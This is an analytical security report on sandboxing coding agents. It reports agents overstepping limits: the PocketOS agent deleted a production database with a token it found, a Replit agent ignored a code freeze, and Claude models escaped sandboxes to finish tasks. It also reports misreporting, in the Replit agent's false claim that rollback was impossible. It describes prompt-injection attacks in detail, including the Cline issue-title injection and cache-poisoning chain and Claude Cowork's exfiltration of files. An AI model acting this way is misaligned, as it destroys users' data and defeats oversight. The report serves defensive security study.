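# Threat Models for Agent-Generated Code: Accidents, Prompt Injection, Hostile Users and Supply-Chain Attacks

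## What a sandbox protects, and the four threats to it

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write code and run commands. A developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent writes a program or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), runs it, reads the result and continues until it finishes or gives up. Agent-generated code means these programs and commands, which run with little or no human review.

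Early coding agents stopped before each command and waited for the user's approval. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) says this works while the user pays attention, but expects most developers to give in to "allow all" eventually. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

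The alternative is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and resources a program can reach. Its limits apply whether or not anyone has read the code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that fewer than 40 percent of the coding-agent users in an online survey ran their agents in a sandbox. The 80 respondents came from the researcher's professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech forums, and Prasakis treats the figure as anecdotal.

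Whether a sandbox is good enough depends on its threat model, which states what it protects, from whom, and what that opponent can do. Threat models differ more than the products' descriptions suggest. Vyskočil and colleagues distrust the agent, any instructions planted in what it reads, and all the code it produces. They trust the host (the machine running the sandbox) and the software that isolates the agent, so their claims do not cover escapes through that software. Prasakis assumes the agent fully controls everything inside the sandbox and makes protecting the host a central goal.

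### From a prompt to running code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project she has just downloaded. Outsiders can introduce text or software at almost every step of this job.

An attack can start with the prompt, since people paste in prompts that others have sent them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's filters are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instruction.

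The agent then opens the project folder and loads its settings, which the project's authors wrote. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a settings file in the project defined a hook, a command that runs automatically when a given event occurs. Claude Code ran the hook during startup, before it asked the user whether they trusted the folder.

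The next threat comes from what the agent reads, including source files, bug reports, web pages and the replies of connected tools. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it reads, as the primary threat to coding agents. According to NVIDIA, these instructions can arrive in repositories, proposed code changes, a project's edit history, files of standing instructions for agents, and replies from MCP servers (programs that link a model to outside tools and data through a shared protocol). The attack works because the model receives both the developer's request and the planted instructions as text, and cannot reliably tell which has authority. Even a vetted tool can deliver planted instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector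 that passes malware checks and still loads a poisoned README file.

The model now replies with a tool call, a request for the surrounding software to carry out an action, and that software returns the output. If the compiler reports an error, the agent edits the code and tries again. If a library is missing, the agent can install it, which puts a stranger's software on the machine. Many packages include an install script, which the package manager runs automatically during installation, before any program has used the library. The package's output is another entry point, because the model reads it on its next turn.

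Injected text can also persist after the job ends. Agents increasingly keep notes and instruction files between sessions, and if an injection gets into one of these files, the agent reloads it at the start of every session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant such an injection weeks before it executes.

### Kernels, containers and microVMs

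According to NVIDIA, an agent's software can inspect a command before it runs, but cannot monitor or control other programs that the command starts. Effective limits therefore have to come from the operating system.

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and network connections. An ordinary program cannot access these directly. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data, and the kernel grants or refuses it. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. All containers on a host share its kernel, so code inside any of them can try to exploit a kernel flaw. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, used to isolate one workload. To reach the host, code inside it must break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the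 virtual machine.

NVIDIA's mandatory controls are limits on outgoing connections, a block on writing files outside the project folder, and a block on changing configuration files anywhere. It recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. These priorities are sensible, since code can do a great deal of damage without attacking a kernel.

### Three routes of harm

The host boundary is the barrier between the sandbox and the machine it runs on. Code can cross it by exploiting a kernel flaw, but there are easier ways. NVIDIA gives the example of `.zshrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs each time it starts. If an agent can add a line to that file, its code can run later outside the sandbox, with all the user's permissions.

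The network boundary separates the sandbox from outside systems and limits both data theft and attacks on those systems. Prasakis cites one such attack from July 2026, when an agent system at OpenAI exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Data can also be stolen through an address the sandbox allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outside party showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now regards approving an address as granting access to every function available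 there.

**Delegated authority** is what the code may do through the credentials it holds or can find, wherever it runs. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. If an agent holds a token that allows deletion and sends a deletion request to a service it is supposed to use, the data are deleted even though neither boundary has failed. NVIDIA notes that sandboxed processes often inherit the developer's keys even when the task does not need them.

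Published schemes focus mostly on the two boundaries. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code built on filesystem and network isolation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts isolation by host, network and "tooling", meaning which tools a model may use and whether it may run code. Restricting tools removes some authority, but it does not stop code from using a key it finds in a file.

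Vyskočil and colleagues began with a container, which they assumed would be sufficient, but ended up adding a firewall for outgoing traffic, a local copy of the code repository where the agent's changes wait for the user's review, and a vault that keeps keys outside the container and inserts them into outgoing requests. The vault lets the agent use a key without seeing it, which prevents theft of the key but not its misuse during the job. Limiting misuse requires giving the key fewer rights. Anthropic observes that an agent that can only read a database is safe to deploy far more widely than one that can write to it.

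These gaps are common. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the same failures recurred during six months of assessments: no access control, tools that ran arbitrary code, no control of outgoing connections, and secrets stored in plain text.

### The four threats

Code can take any of the three routes whether it is merely wrong, follows planted instructions, or comes from a hostile user or a supply-chain attack. A hostile user has legitimate access to a code-running service and uses it to attack the service or its other users. A supply-chain attack arrives through a package, plugin or tool that the victim installs as trusted.

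| Threat | Who determines what the code does | Can that party retry and adapt? | What they want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental bug | The model, by mistake | No opponent exists, though the agent may repeat its error | Nothing | An agent deletes a file that the user meant to keep |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who wrote something the model reads | Yes, with new wording in new places, often without seeing why an attempt failed | Credentials, private files, a foothold on the machine | A file with hidden instructions leads Claude Cowork to upload the user's documents (Anthropic) |
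| Hostile user | The person typing the requests | Yes, at once, with each result on the screen | The service's secrets, other customers' data, free computing power | Crafted prompts evade an application's filters and lead it to generate and run malicious code (NVIDIA) |
| Supply-chain attack | Whoever controls the package, plugin or tool | Yes, by publishing another version | Access to many victims' machines and keys | The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, went after keys to model services (Vyskočil and colleagues) |

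The third column separates accidents from the other three threats, because bugs don't adapt after failed attempts the way attackers can. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts.

Not every product faces all four. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and Anthropic says its sandbox reduces the dangers of malicious dependencies, compromised scripts, social engineering and prompt injection. When Claude runs code on claude.ai, it uses Anthropic's servers, so the company is concerned with protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another.

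One kind of failure is hard to place in the table. Anthropic writes that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete their task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. No outsider chose the harm, so it resembles an accident, but the agent keeps looking for a way around the controls, much as an attacker would. Prasakis avoids the classification by calling the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" to the threat model. That is reasonable when designing a sandbox, but less helpful when deciding which credentials to give the agent, because it then matters a good deal whether the likely problem is a mistake or theft.

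The threats also combine. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker who has registered such a name turns the model's mistake into a supply-chain attack. Planted instructions can lead an agent to install a malicious package or add a poisoned hook to a shared project. NVIDIA warns that such a hook can then affect everyone who clones (copies) the project. Anthropic points out that any outside resource is both code that may run and text that may steer the model. Fixing a package's version and checking its signature address the risk from the code but not from the text.

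### Accident-only design

An accident-only design is a sandbox built for code that fails by mistake, with no attacker causing the failure. The usual controls are time and memory limits, a list of forbidden calls, a restricted working folder, and undo. Developers often state this assumption openly. OpenAI's *human-eval*, a program for testing models on coding problems, shipped with the line that executes model-written code disabled, so that users would first read a warning to run it only inside a robust security sandbox.

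*Time and memory limits* deal with the most common faults. *AgentBay* (2025) lists infinite loops and resource leaks among the defects to expect in generated code. The local executor in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, stops a program after 30 seconds by default, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*. Such a limit keeps the machine usable without anyone having to diagnose the bug, but it covers only the resource it counts. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes how a permitted image library could fill a hard drive with thousands of saved pictures. The same guide says that the company had never observed damage from its restricted interpreter in many uses. That is decent evidence about accidents, but it reveals very little about the risk from attackers.

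*A list of forbidden calls* blocks operations that a program should never need. All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands agent, documents a function named `reliability_guard` that disables calls for deleting files, killing other processes and starting endless copies of a program, but warns that it is "NOT a security sandbox". Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, sorts commands into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and refuses the unsafe ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which erases everything on a disk. The prototype blocked all 20 destructive commands in its test. Lists work well against accidents because a model that makes a mistake will usually use the standard command. They work less well when an agent or attacker looks for another way to do the same thing. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that could not run the `git` command and reached the same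 functions through a Python script. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that attackers could escape the smolagents executor through modules on its permitted list.

*A restricted working folder* limits the damage when an agent writes to the wrong place. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can write only to the folder where it was started and its subfolders, unless the user explicitly permits more. A cleanup script aimed at a directory outside them therefore fails without effect. Claude Code can still read files elsewhere, because programs need system libraries. A mistaken read changes nothing, so this access adds little risk from accidents, but the readable files may include the developer's keys.

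*Undo* reverses damage that the other controls fail to prevent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that logs the files it creates, changes or deletes, so that one command can reverse a bad edit or an unwanted deletion. The log misses files that change as a side effect of a shell command, so the system also keeps a hidden second repository with a snapshot of each step. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's checkpoints also miss changes made by shell commands. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), restoring only the files leaves running programs out of sync with them, because the programs still hold the state from before the restore in memory.

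Yan's prototype copies the project before each uncertain command and restores the copy if the command fails. In the test it recovered from all 20 failures. Copying a 250-megabyte project lengthened one installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, which Yan reports as a 14.5 percent overhead, although the two times imply about 39 percent. Yan's "adversarial" scenarios are syntax errors, destructive logic and dependency conflicts, none of which involves an attacker. The prototype can also miss accidents, because it restores the copy only when a command reports an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder reports success, so the prototype discards the copy. Restoring local files also cannot undo changes outside the machine. Yan concedes that an HTTP request, which programs use to instruct web services, cannot be "un-sent". If an agent creates a server at a cloud provider, restoring the project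 folder leaves the server running, and removing it takes a second request to the provider.

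## An accident with a valid credential: the PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. The agent sent a valid request with a valid token to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, and Railway's servers carried it out. The agent did not exploit a flaw or escape a sandbox.

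Most of the public record comes from two parties with something to defend. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the fuller account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote it while the data were still missing, and he blamed both Railway and Cursor, the code editor whose agent he was using. Railway replied a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

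### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

According to Crane, the Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk space that Railway attaches to a service. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the service.

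The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the service commands. The request, printed in both accounts, contains the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. It doesn't name an environment, so it gave Railway's server no indication that the sender was working on staging. The server deleted the production volume immediately; Crane says it took nine seconds.

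The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway did eventually recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane announces the recovery.

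Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Some accounts say 25 April, probably because Crane wrote his post that Saturday.

### What rests on the founder's word

Railway's Abdelwahab confirms the facts that matter most for security: the agent found the token on the user's machine, the token gave access to everything in the account, and the API deleted volumes with no way to undo it. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the choice of model come from Crane's account. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but he may well be relying on Crane for this, since Railway's servers would have received only the request.

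Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, which was wrong, or at least premature. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up any others. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

It is hard to blame Crane for this, because customers cannot plan around a backup if the provider's own support tells them it does not exist. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In mihaelgirotto01-ai's *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026), a Railway forum thread from ten days before the incident, the company's support bot told another customer that Railway had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers configure themselves.

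The most widely repeated part of the story is the agent's "confession". Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive command without being asked, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane treats this reply as the agent "on the record".

The agent's explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, with Crane's question and presumably the command and its standing rules in its context. A model can produce a fitting apology from that material whatever led to the original call. Some of the statements can be checked against other records. A log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, and Crane says that the rules it cited match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. But no log could confirm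 its statement that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. That statement may be true, but the choice of controls shouldn't depend on it. The request and the token's permissions are enough to explain how the data were lost.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A well-known earlier case gives a stronger reason to distrust what an agent writes about its own accident. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that writes and hosts programs for its users. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and erased the production data. The usual figures for the loss, records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies,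 appear to come from the agent's own messages, so they may be inaccurate.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover in a few minutes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, and said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. He also pointed out that users could restore a whole project from a backup.

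In both cases, only written instructions forbade the deletion. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and it left the agent's database access unchanged. A real freeze would have replaced the agent's database credential with a read-only one. PocketOS relied on written rules against destructive commands, and Crane rightly concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

But Masad's remedy would not have been enough for PocketOS, which already had separate staging and production environments. The separation failed because one token worked in both and was stored where an agent working on staging could read it.

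### Why a sandbox would have let the call through

The usual filesystem controls would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the request changed nothing on the developer's computer.

Restricting which files the agent could read might have helped, since it needed the token, but that depends on where the file containing the token was. Crane says only that the file was unrelated to the task, and Railway says only that it was on the user's machine. If it was inside the project folder, an ordinary sandbox would have let the agent open it. Even if it was elsewhere, a sandbox like Claude Code's, which restricts writing more tightly than reading, might have allowed this.

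Limits on outgoing connections have a different weakness. PocketOS hosted its service on Railway, so a list of approved addresses for this work would probably have included Railway's API. That API uses GraphQL, so every request goes to the same address and the body of the request names the operation. A filter that checks only addresses cannot distinguish a request to list the volumes from a request to delete one. A stricter filter could decrypt each request, read the operation and compare it with a list of permitted ones, but someone would have to write that list for each service the agent uses.

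Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples is making the user type the volume's name, which works on a web page but adds little protection to an API, because an agent that can look up a volume's identifier can usually look up its name too and add it to the request. His other examples, a text message or an email to a person, are better, provided that the agent cannot read the person's messages. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that people approve most prompts without much thought. But companies rarely delete production volumes, so a person is more likely to consider a request to delete one carefully than one of the day's many requests to run a test.

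### How narrow the token would have to be

A token determines what the agent is authorized to do, so the most direct remedy is a narrower token. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens with different levels of access, so Crane was wrong to write that every Railway token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab says that a suitable token was available when PocketOS created its own, but he admits that the setup page did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave the user too much access.

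| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Yes. The agent found a token of this type |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if the workspace contained production |
| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Probably |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | No, if Railway enforces the limit as documented |

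The third row shows why choosing a better token from this list might not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS needed a token to manage its domains, presumably including those of the live service. The narrowest token for that job is a project token for production. Such a token is documented as limited to one environment, but with no stated limit on what it can do there, so it could probably have deleted the volume too. Crane described the existing tokens incorrectly, but his request for tokens limited by operation as well as by place is still valid, because a token that could only change domains could not have deleted a database.

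PocketOS could have protected itself without waiting for such a token by giving the agent a project token for staging and keeping all production tokens off the machine where the agent ran. The staging token alone would have done little good if the agent could still find a broader one, since it went looking for a second credential after the first one failed.

This is also the flaw in one of Railway's reassurances. The company's MCP server lets agents manage projects with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that are never written to disk. Abdelwahab writes that with these predefined tools it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That may be true if the agent has no other way to act, but an agent that can also run shell commands can still find an old token in a file and call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

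Short lifetimes reduce the number of leftover tokens that still work. In its instructions for AI agents, Railway now recommends using the narrowest token sufficient for the task and describes one-hour access tokens for outside applications. Each application requests one of three levels of access, and the user chooses which workspaces or projects it may reach. The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it.

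### Deletion that someone can reverse

When the agent made its call, Railway already had a good defence against mistaken deletions in its dashboard, but had not applied it to the API. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post, describes how it worked. When a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, the system checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, the system restores the volume; otherwise a second process destroys the data.

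The code in that post deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay or lacks certain details about the user and the change. Irreversible deletion was therefore the default, and a caller had to meet several conditions to get a delay. An operation like this should delay deletion by default and require extra conditions to delete immediately.

Railway's staff knew that the API lacked the delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer using the same API operation deleted the wrong one of two volumes and lost a production database. Replying to the customer's request for help, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee wrote that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as documented. The post does not mention an agent. People make this mistake too, which is a good argument for putting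 the safeguard in the service instead of relying on models to behave better.

Railway extended the delay to the API within days of Crane's post, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so the delay would have left him nearly two days to cancel the deletion. His service might still have gone down for a while, but he would not have spent his Saturday reconstructing bookings.

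The delay covers deleting a volume, but customers can lose data in other ways. On 7 May a customer reported replacing a database volume by accident. A reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) said that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that nothing could be done if the customer had wiped it. To the customer, the two operations have the same result. A provider that wants to make mistakes reversible has to find every operation that destroys data, including those not called "delete".

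Separate backups protect against the operations that the provider has missed. A backup is separate only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. Railway's ordinary backups do not meet this condition because they are snapshots tied to the volume, though they are useful when a faulty update corrupts some records. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states that if someone deletes the project or the volume, only exported copies kept elsewhere survive. It recommends exporting the database on a schedule and practising the restoration. With a daily export, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings, instead of working from a three-month-old copy.

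The guide's instructions are weaker than its advice because they have the user create a storage bucket, a container for files, in the same project as the database, where an account token could presumably delete it too. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is the better choice as long as the agent's machine does not hold the credentials for it. Even with a backup, recovery may be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment and backups saved only part of the data.

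### If someone had wanted the deletion

This case is fairly good evidence for accident-only design. A 48-hour delay and an independent copy work without anyone predicting the mistake. They help equally when an agent misreads its task, a script contains a bug or an engineer picks the wrong volume. They are also cheap and leave the agent free to do its job.

They work partly because an accident usually ends with the first loss. The PocketOS agent made one call and did not look for the remaining copies. If an attacker had planted instructions in a file the agent read, and those instructions had led it to the same token, the attacker could have tried to delete the backups first. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists operations for deleting both backups and volumes. Railway now delays the deletion of backups when their volume is deleted, but does not say in its account of the fix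 whether the delay also protects a backup that someone deletes on its own. The attacker could also have looked for an operation that the delay does not cover, such as a wipe.

The delay protects data only if an administrator reads the warning email and acts on it. Crane noticed the loss quickly because his service stopped working. An attacker could time the deletion for the evening before a long holiday, when 48 hours might pass before anyone looked.

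Being able to undo a deletion does not protect against theft. Anyone holding an account token can perform any API action open to its owner, and Railway's API includes operations for managing a service's variables, where developers commonly keep database passwords. An attacker could use those passwords to copy the customer records without deleting the volume. PocketOS would then have had no outage to alert it, and restoring a backup would not have removed the attacker's copy.

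Against accidents, delayed deletion gives the most protection for the least trouble. Against an attacker, it matters more to keep broad tokens away from the agent and to store one copy of the data under credentials that have never been on the agent's machine. A token restricted to managing domains would have blocked the deletion whether it was an accident or an attack, because Railway's server checks what a token permits regardless of the reason for the request.

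## Instructions hidden in a bug report: the compromise of Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

PocketOS lost its database because its agent could access a token with far too many permissions. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, gave an agent in its own development process a much more limited token. Someone still obtained a key that Cline used to publish its software, and on 17 February 2026 used it to release an altered version to Cline's users.

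Cline comes as a code editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs, and as a command-line program installed from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The agent with the weak token was a separate one, which was built on Claude Code and sorted incoming bug reports.

Two accounts cover most of the case. Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, describes in *Clinejection* how it worked and how he tried to report it. Rizwan (2026), writing for the company in *Post-mortem*, explains what Cline did and concedes most of the mistakes. The two agree on almost every technical point, so the record is better than for PocketOS. The main gap is that nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

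### An agent that took instructions from anyone

Cline develops its software in public on GitHub, a site that hosts code and the discussion around it. Anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an automated job that passed each new issue to Claude for analysis and a first reply. The job ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines.

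The settings let any GitHub user start the job by opening an issue, and let Claude run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in a title and have Claude carry it out on the machine running Cline's workflow. Rizwan called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

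Most indirect prompt injections take effect only when an agent happens to read the file that contains them. Here, opening an issue both delivered the text and started the agent, so an attacker could choose when to attack and retry immediately. Keeping the title out of the prompt would not have helped much, because Claude had to read the issue to sort it.

### A command the model could read and a script it could not

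Khan tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key to Anthropic's service. He opened an issue whose title presented installing a package as a routine step. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's workflow, installed the package every time, though Khan does not say how many times he tried.

The package contained an install script, which npm ran before the command returned anything to Claude. Claude could see the command it was about to run, including the package's address, but not the script, which was on another server until the command fetched it. The address looked harmless because it appeared to belong to Cline's own repository, although the code came from an outsider's copy.

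Khan concludes that the model had no opportunity to inspect what it was running. Claude could have downloaded the package and read its files before installing it, but nothing in the workflow required this. The model approved a short command, and npm then ran a program the attacker had chosen. A model can also run code it hasn't inspected when it installs a package whose name it invented, or a plugin whose owner changed it after review.

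Reading the script first would give only limited protection. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* describes a later demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems. A setup script in an ordinary-looking repository fetched its harmful command from the internet only when it ran, so the command was never in the repository for a scanner, a reviewer or the agent to find. The 0DIN researchers recommend that agents show what is in a setup script before running it. In their example, this would have shown that the script downloaded and ran something, but not what it was. That might be enough to make a cautious reader stop, but many legitimate installers do the same thing, and an agent that refused them all would be unable to install a lot of ordinary software.

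Turning off install scripts, which npm allows, would have kept the attacker from hiding code in one. But Claude had a shell, so a different title could have asked it to run the package's code directly. Claude would have had a better chance of noticing that attack, but the defence would have depended on it doing so.

### The cache that two jobs shared

An attacker who got this far could run code on the triage machine, but the machine was temporary and held little worth stealing. Its GitHub token could read the public repository and write to issues, but could not change code. According to Khan, the only secret directly within reach was the key to Anthropic's service. Willison (2026) points out that the job had no access to the secrets for publishing new releases, which limited what a prompt injection could do by itself.

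Those secrets belonged to other workflows, including the ones that built and published test versions of Cline every night. The nightly workflows had their own settings and permissions, but they shared a cache with the triage job. Jobs save files in the cache so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. GitHub gives every workflow on a repository's main branch access to the same cache. Khan stresses that this includes workflows that don't use caching, so a maintainer could have read all of the triage job's settings without finding the connection.

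The attacker could use code running in the triage job to leave altered files in the cache, which a nightly job would then run with the publishing keys available. GitHub partly guards against this by preventing jobs from overwriting existing cache entries, and the triage job lacked the permission needed to delete them. Khan describes a way around both limits that a change to GitHub's cache rules in November 2025 had made much faster.

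The nightly job reused saved libraries from the cache only if their label matched the project's current list of dependencies. This check keeps a build from using outdated libraries by mistake, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can put the correct label on the wrong files.

Restricting the repository token worked as intended, and Rizwan reports that an audit found no unauthorised changes to Cline's source code. But although Cline had given the two jobs separate names and permissions, both could store programs in the same cache. Writing to the cache required no special permission, so the token's limits had no effect there. The temporary machine didn't help either, because GitHub discards it after each job, along with anything an attacker has installed on it, but keeps the cache for the next job.

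Khan found that the keys for Cline's nightly releases were as powerful as the keys for its production releases. Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent OpenVSX, the two marketplaces for editor extensions, tie a key to a publisher, and the same publisher released both the nightly and the production extension. On npm a key can cover a single package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Anyone who took the nightly keys could therefore publish to all of Cline's users through these channels.

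### Reported on 1 January, fixed on 9 February

Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to the address Cline listed for such reports. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February.

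Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, according to Rizwan, who confirms that the company had not acted on the report before then. The repair was simple enough to make on the day Khan first wrote.

Cline also had to assume that someone might already have the publishing keys. It replaced the keys for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list tokens of the exposed kind.

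On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold valid npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and that the old ones no longer worked. It had also audited its past releases and could account for all of them. The audit could show only that nobody had yet used a stolen token to publish. Trying the old token would have shown whether it still worked.

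It still worked on 17 February, when an unknown party used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline wrote to Khan that day and admitted he had been right about the credentials.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan's research and the attack were separate, though many retellings merge them. Khan showed on his copy of the repository that an issue title could make Claude install a package and run its script. He inferred the later steps of a possible attack from Cline's workflow files. He had used the same cache technique in reports to other projects, but he does not describe running the whole chain against Cline. In a later update, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces in part, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

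Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's automation opened an issue in Cline's repository with instructions in the title. About five minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Over the next three days, the account opened and closed several more test issues.

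Whoever stole the token through the triage workflow must have done so before Cline removed the workflow on 9 February, and the issue that Bargury found predates Khan's article by twelve days. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a common but incorrect version of the story, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. It was the publication on npm that came eight days after the disclosure, on 17 February.

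Bargury thinks the attacker found Khan's test copy, and he is probably right. Khan confirmed to him that the copy had been public until recently. Its test issues had been visible since 2 January, and the title of the attacker's issue closely resembles theirs. Khan had tested away from Cline's repository as a precaution, but, awkwardly for him, this probably gave the attacker a working example. That does not excuse Cline, which had already had his report for almost four weeks.

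The theft of the token is harder to establish. Bargury's summary dates the compromise of the credentials to the minute the issue appeared. That is too early if they leaked through a nightly job, because the next one was due about 22 hours later, at around 02:00 UTC. Khan noticed strange failures in the nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February, with traces like those his own published cache-attack tool can leave. He thinks somebody altered the cache, but says it is unclear whether they got in through the triage job. Bargury writes that he could not recover the script behind the attacker's package, although a list at the end of his report marks it as recovered. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token and says a third party used it, but not how that party got it.

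The full chain remains the best explanation because the planted instruction, the failures in the nightly job and the successful use of a stolen token occurred in the expected order. But no published log shows how the token got from Cline's release process to the person who used it.

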